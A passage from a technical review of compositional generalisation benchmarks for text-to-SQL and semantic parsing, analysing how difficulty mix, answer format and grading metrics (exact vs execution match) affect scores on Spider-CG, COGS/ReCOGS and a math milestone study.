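RAT-SQL got the best results. This network records which words in a question match the names of tables and columns, then builds the query step by step as a syntax tree. It starts from word representations learned in advance by another model. The strongest version used representations from GAP, which was pre-trained on questions paired with database tables, much of that data produced by generation models. Here are this version's scores by exact match, which ignores values such as the 4 in `cylinders > 4`.

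| Test set | Writes SQL | Writes NatSQL | Writes NatSQL clause by clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider development questions | 72.7% | 73.9% | 74.5% |
| Substituted, training databases (CG-SUB-T) | 80.9% | 90.2% | 91.4% |
| Substituted, new databases (CG-SUB-D) | 70.3% | 75.0% | 76.7% |
| Appended, training databases (CG-APP-T) | 45.2% | 67.8% | 82.5% |
| Appended, new databases (CG-APP-D) | 44.2% | 60.5% | 68.3% |

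On new databases, substitution lowered the ordinary SQL version's score by 2.4 points and appending lowered it by 28.5. On familiar databases, it scored about 10 points higher on substituted questions but barely higher on appended ones, although it had seen every clause in CG-APP-T during training. Other systems showed the same pattern. RAT-SQL with representations from BERT, a general-purpose language model, fell from 72.0% on Spider's development questions to 47.2% on CG-APP-D. An older system, a graph neural network (GNN) that wrote NatSQL, fell from 54.4% to 25.1%.

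### Writing one clause at a time

The version in the last column of the table trains on single clauses. A question clause often makes no sense alone, so giving the model one clause and asking for the matching piece of the query often wouldn't work. If a question asks about the youngest pet and then how much it weighs, you can't tell from the last clause alone whether "it" is a pet or a person.

Gan and colleagues therefore let the model read the whole question and write only one clause of the answer. A text-to-SQL model of this type has an encoder, which turns each word of the question into a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding words, and a decoder, which writes the query from those numbers. The method has three steps:

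1. A program turns each Spider-SS example into several, one per clause. Each contains the full question, the position of the clause and the clause's NatSQL.
2. The encoder processes the full question, but the decoder receives only the numbers for the words in the clause. For "who is older than ten", it writes a condition on age, and the encoding of the rest of the question indicates whose age.
3. When the decoder has finished every clause, ordinary software joins the pieces and converts the result to SQL.

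On CG-APP-D, the clause-by-clause method with NatSQL beat the ordinary SQL version by 24.1 points, but 16.3 of those came from switching to NatSQL. The clause-by-clause method added the other 7.8, and it added 14.7 points on CG-APP-T.

Part of the gain comes from removing the task that Spider-CG is meant to test, since software combines the clauses and the decoder never has to write a new combination. The method also has an advantage on this test because the program that divides each question is the one that originally cut the clauses, and the joins in a generated question fall where it tends to cut. Its divisions of Spider-CG questions matched the original clauses to within two tokens in 90.4% to 94.4% of cases, depending on the subset. Complex questions that people write from scratch may not divide as neatly.

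With this method, the GNN lost 5.1 points on Spider's development questions, and RAT-SQL with BERT did not learn at all until the researchers changed its learning rates. They did not search more widely for good settings, and more tuning might have raised the clause-by-clause scores.

### What else appending changes

Appending a clause gives the model a new combination, but also a longer question and a harder query. Spider sorts its queries into four levels, from easy to extra hard, based on how many SQL components they have (*Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL*, 2022). A query that counts the cars with more than 4 cylinders is easy. One that lists the European countries with at least three car makers is hard, because it has to join three tables, filter by continent, group by country and filter the groups.

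| Level | Spider development | CG-SUB-T | CG-SUB-D | CG-APP-T | CG-APP-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 24.1% | 28.6% | 37.6% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Medium | 43.1% | 38.0% | 38.4% | 31.4% | 44.3% |
| Hard | 16.8% | 21.1% | 12.0% | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| Extra hard | 16.1% | 12.3% | 12.0% | 39.3% | 30.4% |

An extra condition usually moves a query up a difficulty level, so the appended sets contain almost no easy questions. Appending also enlarges the WHERE clause, a known weakness of RAT-SQL. In the error analysis in *RAT-SQL* (2019), 29% of the wrong queries on ordinary development questions lacked a WHERE clause they needed.

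Some appended questions also need a query template that never occurs in Spider, such as one that uses "or" to join a condition on a column to a condition on a count. Gan and colleagues do not report how many questions have unseen templates, so we can't tell from the published scores how much these questions contribute to the drop.

An experiment on Spider suggests that unseen query structures could lower scores considerably. In *Conversational Text-to-SQL* (2023), Parthasarathi, Zeng and Hakkani-Tür tested a larger T5 model on new databases and new query structures separately. They first kept only the development questions whose query structure, ignoring names and values, had occurred in training. The databases were still new, and the model scored 81.2% by exact match. They then pooled the training and development data and split them again so that the test had familiar databases but new structures.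 After retraining, the model scored 49.4%. One question it got wrong asks how many customers have loans that total more than 5,000. The gold query finds those customers in an inner query and counts them in an outer one, but the model wrote a single query. Unseen structures may also be more complex, and the researchers did not match the two groups for difficulty, so the 32-point difference may partly reflect difficulty.

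Odd wording can also lower scores, and joining clauses often produces it. The text-to-SQL model in *GLARE* handled chains of familiar filters perfectly but scored only 12% on informal questions that required query patterns it had trained on.

### How much of the drop the harder mix explains

A simple calculation, reweighting, estimates the effect of difficulty. It takes a model's accuracy at each level on ordinary questions and asks what the model would score if only the proportions of the levels changed:

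predicted accuracy = Σ (share of level in the new set × accuracy at that level)

In their paper on NatSQL, Gan and colleagues list the accuracy of RAT-SQL with GAP on Spider's development questions as 88.3% for easy questions, 74.0% for medium, 64.4% for hard and 44.0% for extra hard. With the proportions of CG-APP-D, that gives

0.024 × 88.3 + 0.443 × 74.0 + 0.229 × 64.4 + 0.304 × 44.0 ≈ 63.0

The model actually scored 44.2%. The same calculation with Spider's own proportions gives 71.1%, so the harder mix lowers the prediction by about 8 points, a little over a quarter of the observed 28.5-point drop. Using different accuracy figures changes the estimate little. With the model's accuracy by level on Spider's hidden test set, published in *Learning Contextual Representations for Semantic Parsing with Generation-Augmented Pre-Training* (2020), the prediction for CG-APP-D is 62.5%.

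Reweighting also turns the small drop on substituted questions into a larger one. CG-SUB-D has more easy questions than Spider, so the model should have scored 74.6% on it, about 3 points higher than on Spider. It scored 70.3%, about 4 points lower than expected. Gan and colleagues took the similar raw scores on the two sets as evidence that substituted questions resemble natural ones.

The next table repeats the CG-APP-D calculation for the other systems whose accuracy by level is available. GloVe is an older set of word representations that do not vary with context.

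| System | Answer format | Predicted from difficulty | Actual | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAT-SQL with GAP | SQL | 63.0% | 44.2% | 18.8 points |
| RAT-SQL with BERT | SQL | 61.9% | 47.2% | 14.7 points |
| RAT-SQL with GAP | NatSQL | 66.3% | 60.5% | 5.8 points |
| RAT-SQL with BERT | NatSQL | 64.5% | 53.1% | 11.4 points |
| RAT-SQL with GloVe | NatSQL | 58.5% | 34.5% | 24.0 points |
| GNN | NatSQL | 45.6% | 25.1% | 20.5 points |

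Among the RAT-SQL versions that generate NatSQL, the shortfall shrinks as pre-training gets better suited to the task, from 24.0 points with GloVe to 5.8 with GAP. Pre-training seems to reduce whatever makes appended questions hard beyond their difficulty level.

The shortfall includes the effects of length, unseen templates and answer format, so it is not a measure of compositional generalisation. It also includes the effect of faulty gold queries, which at a rate of 5% would lower the score of a model that should get 63% by about 3 points. The four difficulty levels are coarse, and two extra-hard queries can differ a great deal in complexity. If the appended queries tend to be more complex than others at the same level, the calculation underestimates the effect of difficulty. The accuracy figures come from separate training runs, so differences of a point or two are meaningless.

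Accuracy by level is not available for questions about the training databases, but the totals are enough to set a floor. The SQL version got 19.1% of CG-SUB-T wrong. The harder mix of CG-APP-T would hurt most if those errors were concentrated in the levels that grow most. So suppose the model failed every extra-hard question, which accounts for 12.3 points, and that the other 6.8 points were all failures on hard questions. It would then have got 67.8% of the hard ones right and all the rest. On CG-APP-T, such a model would score

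3.3 + 31.4 + 0.678 × 26.0 ≈ 52.3

The actual score was 45.2%. Even under this extreme assumption, at least 7 points of the drop have a cause other than the mix of levels. If the errors were instead distributed across the levels as they are on Spider's development questions, the predicted score would be about 72%, leaving about 27 points that the mix doesn't explain. The clause-by-clause model scored 10 points above the lowest score the extreme assumption predicts for it, so a harder mix could explain its whole drop from 91.4% to 82.5%.

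### Controls that isolate the new combination

Reweighting adjusts scores after testing. A better test would vary only the combination, and researchers have tried several ways to build one.

One way to separate the effect of new combinations from general difficulty is to choose data that models handle well when nothing is new. *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard* (2022) uses only datasets on which a random split gives high accuracy, so that errors on a compositional split can be attributed to the combinations. By this standard CG-APP-T is a better test than CG-APP-D, because the NatSQL version of RAT-SQL scores 90.2% on substituted questions about the training databases and only 75.0% on substituted questions about new databases.

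Another way to match difficulty is by experiment, rather than by counting SQL components. Li and colleagues, the Google group that measures the distance between queries, tested how far a model can generalise from a collection of solved examples. They generated questions at several distances from the collection, then selected them so that the questions at every distance were equally hard for a model that had not seen the examples. Any difference that appears once the model has the examples must then come from distance. On 1,097 questions derived from BIRD, the examples helped less as distance increased, and hardly at all once about three quarters of a question's logic was new. This held whether the model was trained on the examples or given them in its prompt. A set of 953 questions derived from Spider showed a similar decline for examples in the prompt. The same selection could be applied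 to Spider-CG by pairing each appended question with an ordinary one that is equally hard for an untrained model.

The most direct way to control for length is to compare new combinations with familiar ones of the same length. In Spider-CG this would mean adding some of the appended questions to the training set, then testing on two groups with the same number of clauses and the same difficulty levels. One group would reword combinations from training, such as "Show writers" for "List the writers", and the other would use combinations held out of training. Because the model would have trained on long questions, the difference between the two scores would mostly reflect novelty.

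Liu and colleagues included a group of familiar combinations in SPARC-CG, their test of follow-up questions in conversations. Averaged over two systems, accuracy fell from 88.2% on familiar combinations to 60.2% on new ones for the SELECT part, and from 91.8% to 62.5% for the WHERE part. However, they did not match the groups for length or difficulty, and the familiar group was easier than SPARC's ordinary development set, where scores averaged 8.4 points lower. Some of the difference may therefore come from the same kind of shift that affects Spider-CG.

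### Later scores on Spider-CG

Rai and colleagues tested a small T5 model on Spider-CG in 2023 and improved it with two changes to its input. T5 breaks text into fragments called tokens, and it can split a column name such as `pet_age` into "pe", "t_a" and "ge", which loses the words "pet" and "age". The researchers put spaces into such names and spelled out abbreviations such as `avg`. They also put numbered markers around each question clause and the same markers around the matching part of the query. The scores are for exact match, averaged over three training runs.

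| Version of T5 | Spider development | CG-SUB-D | CG-APP-T | CG-APP-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.6% | 69.1% | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| Names rewritten | 71.8% | 74.1% | 65.2% | 54.2% |
| Clauses marked | 64.4% | 69.3% | 69.8% | 53.5% |
| Both | 69.4% | 76.6% | 71.1% | 61.0% |

Marking the clauses did not change the score on Spider's development questions but added 9.6 points on CG-APP-T, as one would expect if the markers help only with combining clauses. Rewriting the names, which has nothing to do with combining clauses, added 9.2 points on CG-APP-D, so a low score there can partly reflect trouble with column names. However, in 50 errors that the researchers read, the model with markers invented columns or misspelled values more often than the model without them.

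ChatGPT was probably the first large language model with a Spider-CG score. *A comprehensive evaluation of ChatGPT's zero-shot Text-to-SQL capability* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested it without giving it any solved examples and scored it by execution match, which compares the results that the predicted and gold queries return. The other two systems in this table had trained on Spider.

| System | Spider development | Substituted | Appended |
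|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B with PICARD | 79.3% | 82.1% | 68.0% |
| RESDSQL-3B with NatSQL | 84.1% | 83.3% | 69.4% |
| ChatGPT | 70.1% | 76.6% | 61.3% |

ChatGPT is useful as a control. If it had no training on Spider, none of the combinations were more familiar to it than others, and its drop of 8.8 points shows how much harder the appended questions are. That is close to the 8 points that reweighting attributes to the mix of difficulty levels, although the two figures come from different metrics. RESDSQL dropped by 14.7 points, so about 6 of those points could be due to its dependence on combinations seen in training. The share of ChatGPT's queries that failed to run also rose, from 2.3% to 8.8%, so it made errors of form as well as meaning on the longer questions.

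This reading has two weaknesses. Liu and colleagues do not separate questions about Spider's training databases from questions about new ones, and a system trained on Spider has an advantage on the training databases. ChatGPT's training data may also have included Spider's questions from the web, which would inflate its score on the original questions.

There appears to be no published Spider-CG score for any model released in 2025 or 2026. Researchers still test on other variants of Spider. *DCG-SQL* (2025) and *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) both use Spider-Syn, which replaces words with synonyms; Spider-Realistic, which removes explicit column names from the questions; and Spider-DK, which requires background knowledge. None of these recombines clauses. The strongest models of late 2026 may therefore do far better than the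 scores from 2022 and 2023.

A new score would also be harder to interpret than the old ones, because current models have probably seen Spider. *SPENCE* (2026) reports that accuracy on Spider drops even when a question's syntax changes only slightly, and that every model tested lost more than 10 points on the most distant rewordings. This suggests that the models have memorised the original questions almost word for word.

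### Language models on other recombined tests

In *CompoST*, Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025) built a test in which they knew exactly which parts a model had seen. The questions are about DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia, and the answers are queries in SPARQL, a query language for data stored as links between things. A model might see "Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson?" and "Who is the spouse of Michelle Obama and parent of Malia Obama?" Together, these contain every part needed for a longer question that asks who is married to Robinson's child and is also Malia Obama's parent.

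The researchers started from large patterns of up to nine links and generated a question for each pattern and for every connected part of it. They made three datasets of 2,803 questions each. The datasets differ in the size of the parts used for training, which contain up to 75% of a pattern's links in the easiest dataset and up to 25% in the hardest. The test questions are the larger of those left out of training. The score is F1, which is 1 when a query returns all the right answers and no wrong ones, and 0 when it returns no right answers.

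| Largest training part | Fine-tuned model | Best result with the parts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of the pattern | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 50% of the pattern | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| 25% of the pattern | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The fine-tuned model, GPT-4o-mini, scored at least 0.92 on its training questions in all three datasets. In the last column, the prompt contained up to ten solved questions that together covered every link in the new question. This nearly removed the effect of the training data, but the models still scored only about half the maximum.

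Size and novelty increase together here, as they do in CG-APP. On the hardest dataset, the fine-tuned model scored 0.01 on patterns of the largest shape, which are also the furthest from anything in training. Schmidt and colleagues address part of this problem with a second score that takes sub-questions into account. A correct answer counts as a success only if the model also answered every sub-question correctly, and otherwise counts as a false positive. A wrong answer counts against the model only if it answered a set of sub-questions that covers the whole pattern, so the model isn't penalised for a part it never understood. By this measure, the fine-tuned model scored 0.31, 0.22 and 0.10.

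Spider-CG could easily use the same idea, since the source questions for each generated question are known. A researcher would count an appended question only if the model had answered both of its source questions correctly. For the SQL version of RAT-SQL, this would separate failures to combine clauses from failures to handle one of them.

Language models also lose points on the older artificial tests when given few examples. In *MC2*, Xu, Yang and Wang (2025) gave three 2024 models just enough examples to cover the words in each test question. For "jump right twice", the prompt might contain "jump", "turn right" and "run left twice" with their answers. When these examples were chosen at random, GPT-4o scored 70.2% on one split of SCAN, 81.5% on COGS and 73.4% on one split of CFQ, a set of questions with SPARQL queries. Specialised methods with more examples had reached 99.7%, 99.2% and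 94.3%.

Xu and colleagues then improved the choice of examples without raising the limit on their number. Their method divides the question into a tree of nested phrases, finds a training example similar to each phrase, and orders the examples from small phrases to large ones. GPT-4o's scores rose to 82.4%, 89.3% and 83.3%. The test questions did not change, so the gains of 7.8 to 12.2 points cannot come from easier questions. Scores for compositional generalisation can therefore change by this much depending on which familiar combinations the model has just seen. The models may have been trained on these public datasets, but that affects comparisons between settings of the same model less than comparisons between models.

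A model can also score low because the training data do not determine the right answer. *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* (2025) compares an easy task from COGS with one that no model could do. The easy task requires a single generalisation that the training data support well. In the hard one, the training data leave the intended rule ambiguous or even contradict it, so a model can fail by drawing a reasonable conclusion from them. The unseen templates in Spider-CG raise the same concern. When no training question uses "or" to join a condition on rows with a condition on groups, a model may have no way to learn which of several equivalent queries the exact-match grader accepts.

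## Errors from the answer format and the grader

A model can understand a question, combine its clauses correctly and still be marked wrong, because most graders compare the output with a single gold answer and the same meaning can usually be written in several ways. When a program generates the gold answers, they all follow its conventions, so a model that learned other conventions in training will look worse than it is. The lower score is easy to mistake for a failure to generalise, because it may appear only on the generated test.

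### Two queries with one meaning

Exact match compares two queries part by part, in any order, so it can reject a correct query built from different parts. In *Natural SQL*, Gan and colleagues illustrate this weakness with a request for students aged 10 or 16. If the request is for student numbers, both of these queries are correct:

```
SELECT id FROM student WHERE age = 10 OR age = 16

SELECT id FROM student WHERE age = 10
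UNION
SELECT id FROM student WHERE age = 16
```

UNION joins the two lists and removes duplicates, but no student number occurs twice, so the OR and UNION queries always return the same results. Exact match still marks one query wrong when the other is the gold answer. A more lenient rule would have to allow for cases where OR and UNION give different results. If the queries returned names, UNION would list two students called Sam once, while OR would list them twice.

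Spider's annotators could write either OR or UNION. Gan and colleagues preferred OR in NatSQL because the question does not mention a union, and accepted that some of the converted queries would no longer match Spider's. Even a perfect NatSQL model would therefore lose marks on Spider. When they converted the gold NatSQL (the version with GROUP BY) back to SQL, 96.2% of the development queries passed exact match, compared with 86.2% for SemQL, an older simplified language. SemQL raised the GNN's score from 47.5% to 51.6% but lowered RAT-SQL's from 62.7% to 58.4%. Gan and colleagues suspect that the limit conversion places on the score matters more as models improve.

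### One model, two formats

RAT-SQL with GAP scored 44.2% on Spider-CG's appended questions about new databases when it wrote SQL and 60.5% when it wrote NatSQL. Gan and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference.

One source of error is a mismatch between training and test labels. Spider-CG's gold queries come from the NatSQL labels in Spider-SS, which sometimes differ from Spider's own SQL. After conversion, 9.3% of the Spider-SS training queries and 5.2% of the development queries differ in structure from Spider's. At least 2.6% of the training queries differ in structure but return the same result, since 93.3% return the same results as Spider's and only 90.7% have the same structure. Other differences correct errors in Spider, which a model trained on the uncorrected labels may repeat. A model trained on Spider-SS also loses marks on Spider because of the mismatch.

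The other explanation is that NatSQL is easier to write when the query is very hard, because it has no set operators or nested queries. On Spider's extra-hard development questions, it raised the accuracy of the same model from 44.0% to 51.8%. Extra-hard questions make up 30.4% of the appended set, so this advantage would be worth

0.304 × (51.8 − 44.0) ≈ 2.4 points

and the smaller gains at the other levels bring the total to about 3. If the advantage is no larger on appended questions than on Spider's, the easier format explains only about a fifth of the difference.

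The size of the mismatch effect is harder to estimate. Each appended question takes clauses from two source questions. If 5.2% of the sources have a different label, at most about 10% of the appended questions contain a piece of one:

1 − 0.948² ≈ 0.10

This leaves out mismatches that arise only when the program joins the pieces, for example when the converter writes UNION and the model writes an equivalent query with a subquery. Scores for a second version of RAT-SQL, which uses BERT, suggest that mismatch is not the whole explanation. The table shows how many points each version gained by writing NatSQL.

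| Test set | RAT-SQL with GAP | RAT-SQL with BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Spider development | +1.2 | +0.1 |
| Substituted, training databases | +9.3 | +3.7 |
| Substituted, new databases | +4.7 | −2.6 |
| Appended, training databases | +22.6 | +9.5 |
| Appended, new databases | +16.3 | +5.9 |

Both SQL-writing versions learned from the same labels and were scored against the same gold queries, so a mismatch should have lowered their scores by about the same amount. But the gain with GAP is more than twice as large on every set. GAP may suit NatSQL well, or the training runs may have differed by chance. Either way, 16.3 points is a poor estimate of how much the answer format lowers a model's score in general.

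### Comparing results instead of queries

Execution match compares only the results of queries, so it does not penalise a query for being written in a different but equivalent form. Gan and colleagues report it only for models that write NatSQL, because the original RAT-SQL leaves out the values in conditions and its queries cannot run. The most useful score, execution match for the version that writes SQL, is therefore missing, but the other scores are still informative.

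| Model, writing NatSQL | Spider development: exact | Spider development: execution | Appended, new databases: exact | Appended, new databases: execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAT-SQL with GAP | 73.9% | 75.8% | 60.5% | 68.9% |
| RAT-SQL with GAP, clause by clause | 74.5% | 76.7% | 68.3% | 75.1% |
| RAT-SQL with BERT, clause by clause | 71.9% | 74.7% | 61.5% | 72.5% |

The first model's score drops 13.4 points between Spider's questions and the appended ones when measured by exact match, but 6.9 points when measured by execution match. For the two clause-by-clause models, the drop shrinks from 6.2 points to 1.6 and from 10.4 to 2.2. The choice of metric thus accounts for about half of the first model's apparent failure and most of the apparent failure of the other two.

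Execution match also makes errors, because a wrong query can return the right result by luck. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, measured the errors of both metrics on 21 systems from Spider's leaderboard. For each gold query, they generated an average of 94 similar but probably wrong queries by changing one detail, such as replacing >= with >. They then filled databases with random rows and kept those on which the gold query and a changed query gave different results. A prediction passes this stricter test, called a test suite, if it returns the same result as the gold query on every database they kept, 42 on average. They read 100 predictions that exact match had rejected and the test suite had accepted, and all 100 were equivalent to the gold query.

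Exact match wrongly rejected 2.6% of predictions on average and 8.1% for the worst-affected system. Execution on Spider's single original database wrongly accepted 6.5% on average and 11.0% on extra-hard questions. With the appended set's mix of difficulty levels, the averages would be about 2.9% for exact match and 7.9% for execution match. Harder questions should therefore make exact match only slightly stricter and execution match somewhat more lenient, which together account for less than 2 of the 6.5 points by which the first model's drop shrinks. Appending may also cause wrong acceptances, because two conditions joined by "and" often leave no matching rows, and a wrong query that returns nothing then agrees with a gold query that returns nothing. The published scores do not show how many of the extra passes are correct queries written differently and how many are accidents of this kind.

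Zhong and colleagues also found a bug in Spider's official script, which ignored join conditions. Across the 21 systems, the rank correlation between official scores and test-suite scores was 0.40 before they fixed the bug and 0.91 after. Exact match can also accept wrong queries by design, for example because it does not check for DISTINCT.

### What went wrong in COGS

COGS, the generated test of sentences and their logical forms, provides a more detailed case because its format is simple enough to change one feature at a time. In this format, the answer for "Noah found a ball" would be

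```
find.agent(x_1, Noah) AND find.theme(x_1, x_3) AND ball(x_3)
```

The logical form for "Noah found the ball" describes a finding event, x_1, whose agent is Noah and whose theme, the thing found, is the ball, x_3. The numbers are the positions of "found" and "ball" in the sentence, counting from 0. The original grader requires the output to match the gold answer character for character, so it marks an output wrong for renaming x_3 to x_7 throughout, although the meaning is the same.

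In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts suspected that such details caused many of the failures on COGS. They trained a small transformer and an LSTM (an older type of network that processes a sentence word by word) 20 times on each version of the data. They found that three features of the format mattered.

Some symbols in the answers carry no information, such as the tokens "x" and "_" that begin every variable. In the training answers, "x" follows a comma 44,846 times, compared with 4,279 times for the most frequent name, Emma. This biases a network towards writing a variable where a name belongs. Removing the two tokens raised the transformer's scores on names in new grammatical roles by up to 19 points, but did not help the LSTM on these names.

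The numbering also makes long sentences harder. COGS tests nested clauses, as in "Noah knew that Emma said that the cat painted", with up to two levels of nesting in training and three to twelve in the test. Deeper sentences are longer, so their answers contain numbers that never occurred in training, and the network has only random representations for these. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples into longer ones and renumbered their variables, without adding deeper nesting. Both networks then did far better than the best published results on deeper nesting, so the earlier failures were mostly due to length and unfamiliar numbers.

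Finally, a variable's number depends on where its phrase appears in the sentence. In training, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects, so they come near the end and their variables have high numbers. In the test they are subjects, as in "The cake on the plate burned", and every published result that Wu and colleagues list for this task is 0%. They moved some objects to the front of the training sentences ("The cake on the plate Noah ate") and inserted the filler "um" to shift positions. In a separate experiment, they added phrases such as "a leaf painting the spaceship" to both subjects and objects.

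| Task and change to the training data | Transformer, before | Transformer, after | LSTM, before | LSTM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name seen as a subject, now an object: remove "x" and "_" | 74.4% | 91.9% | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| Name seen only alone, now an object: remove "x" and "_" | 62.4% | 81.1% | 21.9% | 18.1% |
| Modified noun as subject: move objects to the front | 0.0% | 18.6% | 0.0% | 8.1% |
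| Modified noun as subject: also add "um" | 0.0% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| Modified noun as subject: add "painting" phrases with a new label | 0.0% | 24.7% | 0.0% | 54.9% |
| Modified noun as subject: add "painting" phrases with the old label | 0.0% | 82.7% | 0.0% | 88.7% |

The last two rows are weaker evidence about format than the others because the added phrases show the networks that a subject can have a modifier, which is close to the combination under test. With the old label, the answers also contain the modifier symbol that the test requires. Moving objects and adding "um" produce smaller gains, but these changes leave modified subjects out of the training data.

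ReCOGS removes the redundant tokens and includes the longer examples, the moved objects and the filler words, but not the "painting" phrases. It also replaces each variable number with a random one, using five sets of numbers for each training sentence, so that a model can't predict the number from a word's position. The training set grows from 24,155 examples to 135,547. The new grader, Semantic Exact Match, accepts an answer if a one-to-one renaming of its variables turns it into the gold answer, regardless of the order of its parts. It accepts `table(46) AND sturdy(46)` for `table(1) AND sturdy(1)`, but rejects `table(46) AND sturdy(7)`, which could describe two different objects.

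On ReCOGS, the LSTM and the transformer still scored near 100% on ordinary test sentences and no longer scored 0 on any generalisation task. But when the subject was a modified noun, the LSTM scored only 13.4% and the transformer 4.5%. Scores rose substantially when Wu and colleagues restored the position-based numbers. The original format had therefore made parts of COGS too easy and others nearly impossible, and ReCOGS is the harder test overall.

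Some of the remaining errors concern meaning. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) describes "attraction" errors, in which a noun from an inserted phrase replaces the real subject or object. For "The cake on the plate burned", such an answer would have the plate burning, and renaming variables could not correct it.

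### Composition failures that were grading errors

The same problem occurs in mathematics, even when the grader checks algebra instead of text. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, the 2026 study that divides problems into milestones, models often solved every milestone separately but never the whole problem. This composition gap accounted for 33–48% of the problems, depending on the model, but some of those cases were grading errors.

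The researchers tested six models on 354 problems from NuminaMath, a public collection. A stronger model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, wrote the milestones and their answers. Each model then made eight attempts at each problem given only the problem, eight given the milestones as well, and eight given both the milestones and their answers. It also made eight attempts at each milestone by itself. One correct attempt counted as success. Models had to put their final answer in a box, and a program checked whether it was algebraically equal to the reference answer.

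The researchers had picked problems that a small model, Qwen3-8B-Base, failed eight times in a row although it could solve each milestone. This selects for composition failures, but also for bad reference answers, because a correct solution to a problem with a bad reference answer is marked wrong every time. The percentages therefore describe this set of problems and not mathematics in general. Of 73 problems from two other sources, chosen without the milestone condition, only one fell in the composition gap. Those problems had more and harder milestones, so the model seldom solved all of them.

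GPT-5.5 then reviewed the problems in the composition gap and flagged 22–29% of them, depending on the model, as grading or format errors. These errors included correct answers that the program could not read and reference answers that were garbled or cut off.

| Model | Composition gap | Flagged share of the gap | Gap without flagged problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48.3% | 23.2% | 37.0% |
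| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.3% | 24.9% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 35.3% | 29.1% | 25.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33.3% | 27.5% | 24.3% |

The flagged shares come from an earlier run of the milestone test, so the columns do not multiply exactly. Across all six models, 24–37% of problems remained in the category, and the order of the models hardly changed.

However, the flags are imprecise. Two of the researchers had separately classified 100 problems that one model never solved. On the 74 problems that both they and GPT-5.5 judged, their verdicts about grading errors agreed 69% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.14. GPT-5.5 flagged 6 of the 20 problems where the researchers had found a grading error. The true share could be quite different from 22–29%.

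Some of the remaining failures also have causes other than a failure to combine steps. Of their 100 problems, the researchers attributed 50 to milestones that left out a necessary step and 26 to faulty grading or reference answers. They classified only 18 as genuine composition failures. When they gave these 18 to two other models with all the milestone answers and graded the output by hand, gpt-oss-20b solved all of them at least once and Qwen3-8B, a further-trained version of the Base model, solved 16. Five of the 18 had defective reference answers. In one, the correct answer, a largest palindrome, is 49894, but the reference answer is 4884. On another problem, Qwen gave the right answer in all eight attempts, but the program marked them all wrong because the question had two parts and it read only the last box.

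One problem clearly shows a failure to combine steps. Qwen3-8B solved both of the problem's milestones in all eight attempts, but when given both answers, it still got the area wrong every time, giving 5 or 65/4 instead of 19/4. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b solved the problem in six of eight attempts. Hand grading found far fewer of these failures than the automatic category suggests. However, the retest used Qwen3-8B because the original model was no longer available, and Qwen3-8B may have solved problems on which the original did fail to combine the steps.

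### Checking a new test for these errors

A second grader helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. In the milestone study, GPT-5.5 regraded 997 responses that the program had scored. It accepted 127 that the program had rejected and rejected one that the program had accepted. One of the researchers then judged 34 of the 127 disagreements without seeing either verdict. In 24, the program or the reference answer was at fault, and in the other 10, GPT-5.5 had been too generous. The reason for the program's rejection nearly always predicted which grader was right. When the program could not read an answer, it was wrong in 21 of 22 cases. When there was no boxed answer, GPT-5.5 was wrong in 8 of 9, each time because it had credited unfinished work. Weighted by how often each reason occurred, the results imply that the program wrongly rejected about 8.7% of all responses. The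 answer type also matters. GPT-5.5 reversed the program's rejection in only 2 of 299 responses to competition problems with whole-number answers, compared with 125 of 698 responses to NuminaMath problems.

For Spider-CG, exact match and execution match can serve as the two graders. On the appended questions about new databases, the NatSQL version of RAT-SQL with GAP scored 8.4 points higher by execution match than by exact match, so execution match must have accepted at least about 270 queries that exact match rejected. Reading 100 of them would show how many are correct queries written in another form. Running the rest against a test suite would settle most of them.

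Converting the answers to an equivalent format shows how much of a score depends on the format. For Spider-CG, a researcher could convert the Spider-SS labels to SQL, train the SQL version of RAT-SQL on them, and test it again. If its score rose from 44.2% to nearly 60.5%, the mismatch between labels would be the main cause of the gap, but if the score barely changed, NatSQL itself would be the better explanation. Gan and colleagues do not report this experiment.

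The conversion has to preserve the meaning, or the new scores will measure a different task. An earlier rewrite of COGS removed the variables, and models scored much better on it. Wu and colleagues point out that it represents "A zebra needs to walk" as a zebra needing a zebra to walk, where the second zebra could be a different animal, so part of the improvement was illusory. Grading the converted gold answers against the originals, as Gan and colleagues did for NatSQL, is an easy way to find such losses before training.

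Someone also has to read a sample of the failures. *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks* (2023) argues that human evaluation remains necessary because exact match and execution match both reject some correct queries. If a quarter of 100 randomly chosen failures are actually correct answers, the 95% interval for the true share is roughly 17% to 33%, which is precise enough to distinguish a minor problem from a serious one. Two people should classify the failures separately, since the two researchers in the milestone study agreed on only 67 of their 100 problems. They should also read some of the passes, because execution match errs mainly by accepting wrong queries.

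A researcher should also repeat the failed questions before attributing the failures to the model or the grader. In the milestone study, the original model had eight new attempts with each kind of help on the 18 problems labelled as genuine composition failures. It succeeded at least once on 11 of those problems, with no change to the model or the grader.

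## Clues in generated text that reveal the answer

A test built by a program can make a model look better than it is if the generated text contains clues to the answer. These clues are easiest to see in image-caption tests, where the model only has to choose between a true caption and a false version of it made by a program.

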